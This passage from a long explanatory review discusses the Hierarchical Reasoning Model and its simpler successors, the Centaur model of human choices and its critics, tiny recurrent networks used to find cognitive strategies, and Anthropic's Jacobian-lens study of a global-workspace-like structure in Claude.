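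Ge and colleagues got a similar result on Sudoku. They removed the high-level module and doubled the number of layers in the low-level one. The simpler version did as well as HRM or slightly better, and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

The outer loop made far more difference. Going from one pass to two, which adds a single refinement, raised the ARC-AGI-1 score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. On these puzzles, the loop helps mainly by improving training. ARC Prize found that a model trained with up to 16 passes but limited to one when answering beat a model trained with one pass by more than 15 points. On Sudoku, however, Wang and colleagues had found that extra passes at test time helped.

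Sapient had trained HRM on 960 tasks, including the example pairs from the 400 tasks on which it would later test the model. This was legitimate because HRM never saw the answers to the test grids. In another experiment, ARC Prize trained HRM on those 400 tasks alone, and it still scored 31%. Most of its ability therefore came from practising the tasks in the test rather than from general skill learned on others.

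A person who takes the test sees the example pairs next to the new grid, but HRM receives only the new grid and a puzzle identifier, a code for the task and for any rotation or change of colours. HRM learns what it knows about each identifier during training, so it can't attempt a task whose identifier wasn't in its training.

Sapient's researchers told ARC Prize that showing the model the example pairs instead of identifiers would be a complex engineering problem. They had tried it in earlier versions and said it worked well on larger collections of similar puzzles, but identifiers worked much better on a set as small as ARC. ARC Prize did not check this. Their explanation is a reasonable defence of an engineering choice, but it implies that the score measures something narrower than working out a new rule on the spot.

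A stronger defense of the brain theory is that neuroscience did supply the part that mattered. Feedback connections were also among the three ideas from neuroscience, and Wang and colleagues said that brain rhythms had inspired the correction after every pass. But an earlier network, the Universal Transformer, already had a refinement loop and a form of halting signal. The brain theory also covers the part that hardly helped, so engineers can't use it to tell which part matters.

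### A state that should stay put

HRM's training method was another design choice that drew on mathematics as well as neuroscience. When a network loops, every parameter acts at every step, so calculating a parameter's exact effect on the answer requires storing all the intermediate states and working back through them. This takes a lot of memory, and the brain probably doesn't do it. Wang and colleagues used a shortcut that works back through only the last update of each module and treats everything earlier as constant.

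The shortcut assumes that once HRM has found the solution, further computation leaves its state alone. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, write the assumption like this, with F standing for one whole pass:

z* = F(z*, x)

A state z* that satisfies this equation is a fixed point. For a fixed point, there is an exact formula for the effect of a parameter θ:

dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ

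The shortcut calculates only ∂F/∂θ, the effect of θ within the last pass. J measures how strongly the new state depends on the old one, and I is the matrix version of the number 1. If J is small, the first factor is close to I and the shortcut is nearly right.

A numerical example shows how the shortcut can go wrong. If F is 0.1z + θ, the fixed point is θ/0.9, so raising θ by 1 raises the fixed point by about 1.11. The shortcut gives 1, which is close. If F is 0.9z + θ, the fixed point is 10θ, so the true effect is 10, but the shortcut still gives 1. If the state hasn't settled at a fixed point, the formula doesn't apply.

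On puzzles as hard as those in training, HRM kept a correct solution once it had found one, as the theory required. Ren and Liu then gave it Sudokus with only one row or one cell blank, and it held a stable answer only about 75% of the time. Sometimes it solved the puzzle in the first pass or two and then changed the correct solution, and sometimes it was wrong on every pass, even with a single cell to fill. HRM's design doesn't force it to copy the given digits, so it can overwrite those too.

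Ren and Liu traced the problem to training. The shortcut cuts the link between passes, so each pass learns to solve an extremely hard puzzle by itself and gets little practice with nearly finished ones. They therefore added a copy of each training puzzle with some of the blanks filled in. The failures on easy puzzles disappeared, and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. Their explanation had implied that this practice was missing, and supplying it produced the change they wanted, so the explanation does well on the tests of both prediction and intended change.

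### Sudden solutions and false ones

Ren and Liu found that when HRM works on a single Sudoku, its error drops quickly at first, stays level for many passes, and then either falls to zero almost at once or never gets there. Averaged over many Sudokus, the error falls smoothly from pass to pass, as though HRM were steadily improving its answers. For example, if one puzzle in ten gets solved at each pass, the average error falls in a straight line even though no puzzle improves gradually.

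During the level stretch, HRM is often stuck at a false fixed point, a wrong grid to which its state keeps returning. Ren and Liu counted the repeated digits in the rows, columns and boxes of such grids. At one false fixed point, the count was lower than in nearby states, so moving towards the correct solution would first have increased it. Ren and Liu think it is too early to say that HRM works by reducing this count.

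Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is guessing rather than reasoning, which seems a little unfair. Wang and colleagues thought the intermediate grids resembled a search that backtracks from dead ends, and such a search may also show little progress until it succeeds. The stronger evidence for guessing is that the outcome depends on where HRM starts. In the puzzle that Ren and Liu examined most closely, a state that began nearer to the true fixed point reached the solution in one or two passes, while one that began nearer to the false fixed point stayed there for a long time or forever.

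If success depends on the starting point, trying more starting points should help. Ren and Liu made nine extra versions of each puzzle by relabelling the digits, for instance by swapping the 3s and 7s. They also used ten copies of HRM saved at different times during training. They then took the most common answer among the runs that halted.

| How HRM answered | Original training | Training with easier puzzles added |
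|---|---|---|
| One run | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Vote across ten saved copies | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Vote across relabelled puzzles | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both kinds of vote | 85.4% | 96.9% |

Most of the rise to 96.9% comes from voting, which helps many systems that make inconsistent mistakes, whatever the cause. The figure is therefore weaker evidence for the fixed-point analysis than the disappearance of the failures on easy puzzles. Still, Ren and Liu got these gains without changing HRM's architecture, and they ignored its two modules in their analysis because earlier ablations had shown that the split mattered little.

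Researchers disagree about what to do with the fixed-point assumption. Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, tried to make it true by adding training penalties that push the state towards a stable equilibrium. They report 93.7% on Sudoku-Extreme with 5 million parameters, but they also made several other changes, so it's hard to know how much the stability contributed. Another researcher had already got good results by dropping the assumption.

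### The Tiny Recursive Model

In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal published *Less is More*, which introduced a simpler version of HRM called the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). The paper argues that HRM's biological arguments and the lack of an ablation table make it hard to tell which parts help and why. It also points out that HRM makes only four updates before it applies the training shortcut, and that its states are clearly still changing at that point, even in a longer run that Wang and colleagues had published.

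TRM has a single two-layer network and two states with plainer names: the current answer and a scratchpad. The network updates the scratchpad six times, using the puzzle, the answer and the current scratchpad, and then updates the answer once. Training backpropagates through all seven updates without assuming that the state has settled.

This version solved 87.4% of Sudoku-Extreme with 5 million parameters. When Jolicoeur-Martineau put HRM's training shortcut back, the score fell to 56.5%, almost the same as HRM's. Using separate networks for the two jobs gave 82.4%, so splitting the work between two modules did some harm. Keeping two states helped, since the score was 71.9% with one state and 77.6% with seven. Jolicoeur-Martineau suggests that a model with one state has to store its answer and its working in the same place, while there's no need to divide the working any further. This explanation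 for HRM's two states doesn't refer to the brain.

*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) offers a different explanation. It conjectures that a separate answer helps because it gives the network access to earlier steps. The paper describes a later design, the Simple Recursive Model, which has only one state and provides that access through a direct connection instead.

TRM also scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with HRM's 40.3% and 5.0%. The best ARC-AGI-2 result in Jolicoeur-Martineau's comparison was 29.4%, from a system built on xAI's Grok-4, and language models have improved a great deal since. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports a score of 97.5% for that model on ARC-AGI-1. HRM and TRM remain interesting because they achieved their results with so few parameters.

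Jolicoeur-Martineau acknowledges having no theory of why looping a tiny network works so much better than using a larger, deeper one, but suspects that larger networks memorise the few training examples too closely. TRM shows that the brain-based explanation was unnecessary, but does not provide a complete explanation to replace it.

### What the two modules turned out to do

The hierarchy adds little to HRM's scores, but its two modules have separate parameters and might still have learned different functions. TRM uses one network for both levels, so any difference between them has to come from the context in which the network runs, as *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (Miyanishi and Morimura, 2026) points out.

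Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, tested this by changing the states directly. On Sudoku, freezing the high-level state early lowered accuracy by about 9 points, while freezing the low-level state made almost no difference. When they replaced the high-level state with one from another puzzle, HRM's output moved towards that puzzle's digits. So the high-level state seems to hold the developing solution, much as Jolicoeur-Martineau had proposed.

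On mazes, the roles changed. From the fourth step onwards, replacing the low-level state with one from another maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points. Doing the same with the high-level state had little effect until the final step. The module intended for quick details held the route, which is surely the closest thing to a plan in this task. The modules have separate functions, but these depend on the task, and the neuroscience labels don't predict them.

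Rodrigues and Kang also tried to find the specific features that HRM uses. Their probes detected whether a cell broke a Sudoku rule with about 88% accuracy. But when they removed the directions in the activations that the probes used, HRM did no worse than when they removed random directions. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Removing the 50 most active features lowered HRM's Sudoku score by 3.63 points, and removing 50 random features lowered it by 3.40.

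The method may have picked out the wrong features, or HRM may spread its computation so widely that no small set of features matters much. To check whether the questionable shortcut used in HRM's training was to blame, Rodrigues and Kang trained a version without it. Removing features did far more damage in that version, but removing the top 50 still had nearly the same effect as removing a random 50, at 29.64 and 29.63 points.

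Rodrigues and Kang describe HRM as refining its answer step by step, while Ren and Liu describe it as guessing. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because Rodrigues and Kang mostly report averages over many puzzles, and Ren and Liu also found smooth improvement in the averages.

The brain theory helped Wang and colleagues design a model that worked, but it also led them to the wrong explanation of why it worked. Correcting the mistake took about two months and little money. ARC Prize's official scoring runs cost $148.50 and $201, and Jolicoeur-Martineau usually needed less than 36 hours on a single graphics processor to train a model on Sudoku. The researchers only had to swap a part, retrain the model and compare the scores, without understanding HRM's activations. They could do this because HRM was small and Sapient had published it. Finding out how the remaining parts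 solve a Sudoku has been much harder, even though the network has only 27 million parameters and anyone can download it.

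## Centaur, a language model trained on psychology experiments

A team led by Marcel Binz at Helmholtz Munich, a German research centre, built Centaur by collecting records of what people did in psychology experiments and training a language model to predict each choice. Unlike the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, Centaur did not begin with a theory of how the brain works. Allen Newell argued in 1990 that psychology needed one unified theory of the mind, and *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur as a step towards such a theory.

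### Ten million choices in plain English

The training data, called Psych-101, come from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. Binz and colleagues used only experiments that had public records of every trial and that they could put into words without losing much information. They converted each experiment to text by hand. Each transcript contains the instructions and then one participant's whole session. In one task, the participant chooses between two slot machines, B and C, to win points. The participant presses C and gets −8 points, presses B and gets 0, and so on. Double angle brackets mark each choice.

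Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta. They left its 70 billion parameters unchanged and added small sets of new ones, called adapters, to its layers. The adapters have roughly 100 million parameters, or 0.15% of the original number. They were trained only to predict what people chose, not the rest of the text. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor.

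The score for each prediction is the negative log-likelihood:

score = −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Suppose the model gives C an 80% chance. The score is −ln 0.8, or 0.22, if the person presses C, and −ln 0.2, or 1.61, if they press B. A model that always gives each option a 50% chance scores 0.69. Lower scores are better, and a confident mistake raises the score a lot.

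### New people and new tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They compared it with plain Llama and with 14 models from psychology and statistics, each specialised for particular tasks. Centaur beat the specialised model in every experiment that had one, with a single exception. They then tested Centaur on tasks that weren't in Psych-101.

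| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

In the first row, Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama. This improvement is clear but not enormous. The gap in the third row is big in large part because the specialised model performed poorly. Binz and colleagues had fitted that model to a task with two options, and it did little better than guessing among three, which scores 1.10. Centaur also did well on six further kinds of experiment, though its lead over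 Llama on one of them, a task with long sequences of decisions, was small enough to be due to chance.

Centaur could also adjust to each participant by using their earlier choices, whereas each specialised model used one set of parameters for everybody. In two experiments, Binz and colleagues estimated a noise ceiling, the best score any model could get by treating each question separately, given that people don't always answer the same question in the same way. Centaur beat the ceiling because it picked up patterns across the session. When they showed it each question alone, it only matched the specialised models, so its entire lead in those two experiments came from using the participant's earlier answers.

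### The match with brain scans

Binz and colleagues also tested whether Centaur's activations had come to resemble human brain activity. They used scans of 94 people performing a version of the spaceship task, and fitted a simple formula to predict activity in each brain region from the activations. Centaur's activations gave better predictions than Llama's at every layer they tested, although Centaur had not been trained on brain data.

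Centaur's activations matched brain activity most closely in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and the participants were pressing buttons with their right hands. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Centaur's ability to predict choices may explain this. If a model can predict which button a person is about to press, its activations should help predict activity in the part of the brain that moves the finger, even if the model doesn't arrive at its prediction the way the person arrived at the choice.

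A second set of scans came from five people reading 1,000 short sentences. Fine-tuning improved the correlation by only 0.007, which was not statistically significant at any single layer. Binz and colleagues mainly wanted to show that training on experiments hadn't damaged the match Llama already had, and the result supports that.

### Taking away the instructions

People in an experiment try to follow the instructions. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur's predictions also depend on the instructions. They took the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best and altered the text in three ways.

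- *No instructions.* They deleted the description of the task but kept the record of what happened on each trial.
- *No context.* They deleted everything except the participant's choices, which left only a string of letters.
- *A misleading instruction.* They replaced the description with an order to output the letter J every time, whatever the rest of the text said.

Without instructions, or with the misleading one, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks and Llama on two. Given only the string of letters, it beat the specialised models on two of the four. But on every task, it did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions. Liu and Ding accept that Centaur is sensitive to context, but conclude that it doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

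A simple calculation shows how the most informative result, the one with the string of letters, could come about. Suppose people repeat their previous choice 80% of the time. A model that always gives repetition an 80% chance, with no information about the task, will have an average negative log-likelihood of 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61, or about 0.50. Lower is better, and the specialised models averaged 0.56 across Psych-101. Good scores can therefore come partly from habits that have little to do with the thinking an experiment was meant to study.

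The other two results are weaker evidence against Centaur. In one task, participants decide whether to plant trees in a garden. Even without the instructions, the record shows that a participant pressed J, got nothing, and would have got 50 points by planting the tree. A person could work out most of the task from a few lines like that. In the test with the misleading instruction, Centaur has to predict what a participant will do, and the record shows the participant repeatedly pressing other keys despite being told to press J. A sensible psychologist would also stop expecting J. The first choice of each session would be more informative, because the record doesn't yet contradict the instruction.

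Liu and Ding say that their findings don't invalidate the general approach. Some news coverage made much stronger claims. A Neuroscience News article credited to Yan says the study proves that a model can look human while being "completely hollow underneath", but the model did better with the original text, which a hollow model would not have done. Live Science reported that the researchers had inserted the instruction "Please choose option A" into multiple-choice questions, but the actual instruction was the one about the letter J, and the tasks included gardening and slot machines.

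In an email to Live Science, Ding compared Centaur to a student who has overprepared for an exam and learned tricks for guessing the answers. If the same tricks work on the practice questions and the exam, the exam won't reveal the guessing. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who cites Centaur's success on new tasks, since people may repeat their choices about as often in a task about magic carpets as in one about spaceships. Liu and Ding also mention an earlier study by Xie and Zhu, who removed crucial information from the instructions and found that Centaur still did much better than the specialised models.

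### Tide tables

Even if Centaur passed all these tests and predicted people as well as anything could, it still might not explain them. Van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, draw a comparison with tides. People could predict the tides long before they could explain them by the moon's gravity. A tide table gives the height of the water at a given place and hour, but it doesn't explain why the water rises and falls. In the same way, a huge table of what people do in each situation would not explain why they do it.

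The comparison with a tide table is slightly unfair to Centaur, which made useful predictions about experiments it had never seen, as a table could not. But predicting more cases doesn't explain them. Van Rooij and Guest also reject the inference that Centaur works like a human mind because its internal activity correlates with brain scans. A digital clock and an analogue clock show the same time, and parts of one will correlate with parts of the other, yet they work in completely different ways. More controversially, they argue that training a system to reach human-level cognition would take an impossible amount of resources, but their point about tide tables doesn't depend on this claim.

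*Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. It argues that Centaur could model almost any data with some statistical regularity, including data that people didn't produce. However, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted human players in economic games with 64% accuracy but an artificial player with only 35%, much as people had in the original study. The finished model therefore seems to have learned something particular to people, though Llama could presumably have learned the artificial player's habits by the same training method, given enough of its games.

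The two sides also disagree about what Centaur's creators claimed. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) interprets them as proposing Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory, because they take matching behaviour to indicate matching mechanisms. Centaur's creators conclude more modestly that the next step is to translate the model into a theory. But they also call it a "foundation model of human cognition", so it's easy to see why critics thought they were making the larger claim.

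### Using a predictor to find a simpler model

A model can help people find explanations even if it provides none itself. *The Integration of Explanation and Prediction in Behavioral Science* describes two research traditions, each with a strength the other lacks. Researchers who look for causes often study one factor at a time, and learn that it matters but not how much. Those who aim to predict learn how factors combine, but the patterns they find may not be causal or may fail when conditions change.

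Binz and colleagues show how the two might work together. In an earlier experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts approved of them. The experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. Binz and colleagues gave the transcripts to a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 and asked it to explain the choices. It suggested, among other things, that people pick the product with more approvals and follow the most accurate expert if there is a tie.

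They turned this into a formula and scored it with AIC, a measure that penalises extra parameters and where lower is better. The formula scored 181.7, better than the three strategies in the original study. Centaur scored 72.5, which meant that a lot of the behaviour the formula failed to predict had to be predictable. Without that comparison, they might have put the formula's remaining errors down to chance.

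They then looked at the ten choices where Centaur beat the formula by most. In one of them, the first and fourth experts approved of product A, and the second, third and fourth approved of product B. The formula predicts B, by three approvals to two, but the participant chose A. People seemed to give the best expert extra weight even when there was no tie. Binz and colleagues therefore blended the two rules:

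value = σ × (best-expert score) + (1 − σ) × (number of approvals)

The best-expert score gives the four experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so A gets 1.125 and B gets 0.875. If σ is 0.9, A's value is 0.9 × 1.125 + 0.1 × 2, or about 1.21, and B's is 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 3, or about 1.09. The blended rule now favours A, as the participant did. The rule fits on one line and scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

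This is good evidence that a predictor nobody understands can lead to a model that people can read. But it comes from only one task, and the method depends on why the predictor does well. If Centaur had been ahead because people tend to press the same key twice, researchers would have learned nothing from the gap about how people weigh advice. The blended rule also only describes choices. Psychologists would need further evidence, such as how long each choice took, to find out whether people combine the two strategies or use one on some trials and the other on the rest.

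*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes a cycle in which software suggests an experiment, a model such as Centaur generates the data, and other software looks for theories that fit them. This would save a lot of time, but only if the artificial participants behave like real ones. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur play whole sessions of a slot-machine task by itself, it earned 54.12 points on average, compared with 52.78 for people. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur on three tasks and found that the behaviour it generated differed systematically from people's, even though it predicted people's behaviour accurately.

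Both can be true because predicting a person's next choice is a different task from playing alone. When Centaur predicts a person's twentieth choice, it is given the nineteen choices that the person actually made. When it plays alone, it is given its own earlier choices, so a small early bias can affect everything that follows. *Toward an automated science of the mind* requires regular checks against data from real people. These checks seem essential, because without them a theory that fits Centaur's choices perfectly might describe Centaur rather than people.

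### Networks small enough to read

*Nature* published *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) on the same day as Centaur's paper. Li Ji-An and Marcelo Mattar had also worked on Centaur, but here they took almost the opposite approach. They trained a separate network on the choices of each animal or person, and many of these networks had only one to four units. Each unit holds one number, which the network updates after each choice and its outcome. The network is recurrent because it feeds these numbers back into itself.

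In one experiment, monkeys chose between two options, one of which was rewarded more often, and the better option sometimes changed without warning. Ji-An and colleagues interpreted a network with one unit by plotting how its preference changed after each possible event. They measured the preference as the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing the first option, which is 0 when both choices are equally likely and about 1.39 when the first has an 80% chance.

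The plot can distinguish between theories. An ideal reasoner who knows that only one option is good at a time should treat a failure of the first option as evidence for the second, and move towards it. In a simple reinforcement learner, the preference for the first option should only weaken, drifting back towards 0. The network for one monkey drifted back towards 0. Its plot also had curved lines where the standard model has straight ones, which suggests that the monkey's learning rate depended on how strong its preference already was.

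Ji-An and colleagues found a rule in a trained network with two units that psychologists had missed. When an option went unrewarded, its value moved towards the value of the other option, whereas the usual models of forgetting assume that it fades to zero. They wrote this rule as a readable equation, of the sort ACT-R uses, and added it to an ordinary reinforcement learning model. The model improved as they expected, and predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the network did.

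On the animal tasks, these small networks beat more than 30 established models, and larger networks did no better, though Ji-An and colleagues concede that some of the gains were "numerically modest". For human behaviour, the best predictions came from networks with 5 to 20 units. These are too complex to read from a simple plot, so the researchers summarised them with approximate linear equations. Networks with two to four units are easier to read and still beat the standard models with the same number of changing quantities, but their predictions were somewhat worse than those of the larger networks.

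The networks also needed 500 to 3,000 trials from each subject before they outperformed the standard models, but the people in these experiments had each completed only 150 to 200. Ji-An and colleagues addressed this by training a large network on everyone's data and then training a tiny one to imitate its predictions for a single person. In a test on one mouse, this reduced the trials needed from 3,000 to 350.

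The main disadvantage of tiny networks compared with Centaur is their narrow range. Each one models a single subject on a single task. It can't process written instructions, and a network trained on a monkey's choices between two options can't model logical reasoning. Ji-An and colleagues also expect difficulties with more complex tasks.

Binz and colleagues also hope to learn from Centaur's internals. They suggest using sparse autoencoders to find out how it represents a task, then running new experiments to test whether people do anything similar. This kind of mechanistic interpretability would be hard, because Centaur has about 2,600 times as many parameters as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, in which sparse autoencoders failed to find features that mattered. Success would show how Centaur predicts people's choices, but people may make those choices differently. Training compared only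 the choices, so it did not push Centaur to reach them the way people do. At present, a psychologist can use Centaur to forecast which slot machine a person will try next, often quite well, without knowing how the person chooses or how Centaur makes its forecast.

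## The search for a global workspace inside Claude

Centaur's creators hope to look inside their model and compare what they find with people. Researchers at Anthropic have already tried something similar with Claude, a language model that nobody designed to follow a theory of the mind. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that training gave Claude a structure resembling one that a theory of human consciousness attributes to the brain. The researchers used that theory to list properties to look for in Claude after it was built.

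### A store that every specialist can use

In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain contains many specialised processes that work at the same time and largely in isolation. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* (2026), gives the example of the process that turns the sounds of a familiar language into words. In Baars's theory, a global workspace connects these processes. It holds very little at once, but whatever it holds is available to all of them.

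Suppose someone smells smoke while reading. Once the smell enters the workspace, they can say that something is burning, remember the toaster and walk to the kitchen. Speech, memory and movement all use the same information. Information that stays outside the workspace can still affect what people do, as when they adjust their balance, but they can't report it or reason with it.

Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux turned this idea into a theory about neurons. They proposed that neurons with long connections, which are most common in the frontal and other association areas, amplify one piece of information and share it across the brain. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes the signs that such a workspace should leave.

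- *Broadcast.* Many different processes can use the same content.
- *Limited capacity.* One content keeps others out, which is why people absorbed in a task can fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit.
- *Ignition.* A faint image either dies away in the visual areas or, about a quarter of a second after it appears, sets off sudden activity across much of the brain. An image exactly at the threshold of visibility does one or the other, with little in between.

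### The Jacobian lens

People can usually put the contents of their workspace into words, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for activations that Claude could put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change in an activation affects the words Claude is likely to produce. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly.

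1. *Nudge.* The researchers choose a layer and a token, and calculate how a small change in the activation there would change the last layer's activations, both at that token and at every later one.
2. *Average.* They average the result over many positions in 1,000 texts. If h is the activation at the chosen layer, J is the average of ∂h(last)/∂h.
3. *Read.* To read a new activation, they multiply it by J and then apply Claude's own final step, which turns last-layer activations into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the reading.

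Averaging across texts separates what Claude could generally say from what it happens to say in one text. For example, strengthening one pattern of activations might raise the score of "spider" by 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 in three texts, while strengthening another might raise it by 1.2 in the first text and lower it by 0.6 in each of the others. The first pattern counts as a representation of "spider" because its average effect is 0.8, while the second pattern's is zero.

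An older method, the logit lens, skips J and applies Claude's final step directly to the middle layers, which assumes that they use the same code as the last layer. This works well near the end of the network and badly earlier on. On a question that Claude answers by first working out "Mars" and then "red", both lenses show those words in the later layers. In earlier layers, the J-lens shows "color" while the logit lens gives fragments such as "vah". Gurnee and colleagues also removed the directions that each lens had found for such intermediate steps. Removing the J-lens directions changed Claude's output about twice as much as removing the logit lens directions.

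The J-lens gives every token in Claude's vocabulary its own direction in the activations. The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so some mixture of these directions could reproduce almost any activation, and describing an activation as a mixture would not distinguish it from others. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the mixtures that use only a few directions, usually no more than 25, and none in a negative amount.

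In a two-number example of how this divides an activation, "cat" is the direction (1, 0), "dog" is (0, 1) and "pet" is (1, 1), and only one direction can be used at a time. The activation (2, 1) isn't on any of them. The nearest point on one of them is (1.5, 1.5), which is 1.5 times "pet" and leaves a remainder of (0.5, −0.5). Measured by squared length, 4.5 of the total of 5, or 90%, lies in this miniature J-space. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model studied most in the paper, the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance at every layer.

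### Soccer, citrus fruit and spiders

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. The J-lens showed "Soccer" just before Claude answered soccer. They then ran the test again, replacing the activation's "Soccer" component with an equal amount of "Rugby", and Claude answered rugby.

The researchers also tested whether any representation of rugby would have had this effect, wherever in the activations it was. They derived a representation of each concept without the J-lens and split it into the part inside the J-space, which typically held only 6–7% of the variance, and the part outside. They then scaled both parts to the same strength and used each for swaps. Swapping the inside part put the new word among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part.

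In another test, researchers told Claude that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and added the "lightning" direction while Claude was reading the question. Claude reported a thought about lightning. It did not say the word elsewhere in its reply, so the direction doesn't simply force Claude to say "lightning". Claude also named the added concept in most trials with other concepts.

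Claude can also hold a concept in the J-space while writing about something else. When it was told to concentrate on citrus fruit while copying a sentence about a crooked painting, the J-lens showed "orange". When it was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence, the J-lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". The evidence for deliberate control is weaker than these examples suggest, because merely mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the J-space nearly as often as asking Claude to concentrate on it. Telling Claude that the concept was irrelevant reduced its presence but did not eliminate it.

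The most useful swaps concern reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude must identify an animal the sentence doesn't name. The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, and replacing it with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such problems, the swap produced the intended new answer 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% of the time on the smaller Haiku 4.5. These swaps are causal interventions, the strict test that Geiger and colleagues recommend, applied to a network far too large to follow by hand.

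The results were weaker when the researchers tested broadcast, meaning whether many processes can use the same representation. Replacing "France" with "China" correctly changed Claude's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But over a wider set of countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Swaps failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them inside it in a form that the J-lens misses.

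### Spanish without "Spanish"

Global workspace theory holds that people do practised tasks without using the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in Claude with passages whose language the text never named. For a Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude processed the question.

| Task | Usual answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
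| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give that language's word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the country's currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway, with a French sentence inserted | Yes | Yes |

The researchers found the same pattern across eight passages. "Spanish" was in the J-space during every task, but only some tasks depended on it. Claude presumably doesn't need the label to continue the passage, because it can use the Spanish words themselves.

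In a second experiment, Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires it to keep track of how many characters it has written. No numbers appeared in the J-space during this task, and swapping any count in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the number of characters, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. Claude had the count in every case, but the count entered the J-space only when Claude had to report it or do something new with it.

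They also suppressed the J-space as a whole. At each token, over a band of layers, they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions, except those for words that Claude was already likely to say next. Claude still classified the mood of a text, answered multiple-choice questions and picked facts out of a passage about as well as before. With the heaviest removal, its score on two-step reasoning fell to nearly zero. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

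Removal hurt performance on school mathematics problems much less when Claude wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. This supports Korbak and colleagues' argument that a chain of thought serves as working memory.

Researchers still cannot easily predict which tasks need the J-space. Removing it badly damaged performance on analogies but barely affected picking the odd word out, although both tasks seem to require comparing meanings. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a task could be defined as "automatic" for a language model if it does not depend on the J-space. If researchers adopt this, the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space becomes true by definition and is no longer a finding. The experiments on Spanish and line breaks avoid this problem because, before knowing the results, the researchers chose tasks that seemed automatic.

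### Dehaene and Naccache's tests

Anthropic invited Dehaene and Naccache to comment, and they exchanged questions with the team in May and June 2026, before the paper was finished. The theory is partly theirs, so they have a stake in the outcome. They call the discovery a landmark and think many of the parallels hold, including reportability, broadcast and the division of labour between deliberate and automatic processes.

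Some of the evidence for broadcast comes from how the network is wired. In the middle layers, the next stage of the network amplifies J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. A small group of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another, specialises in passing these directions along. Disabling the top 1% of these heads cut the rate at which Claude reported a planted concept from 54% to 9%, while disabling the same number of random heads did not reduce it. The experiment with the heads is more informative than the amplification, some of which is expected because J-lens directions are chosen for their effect on later output.

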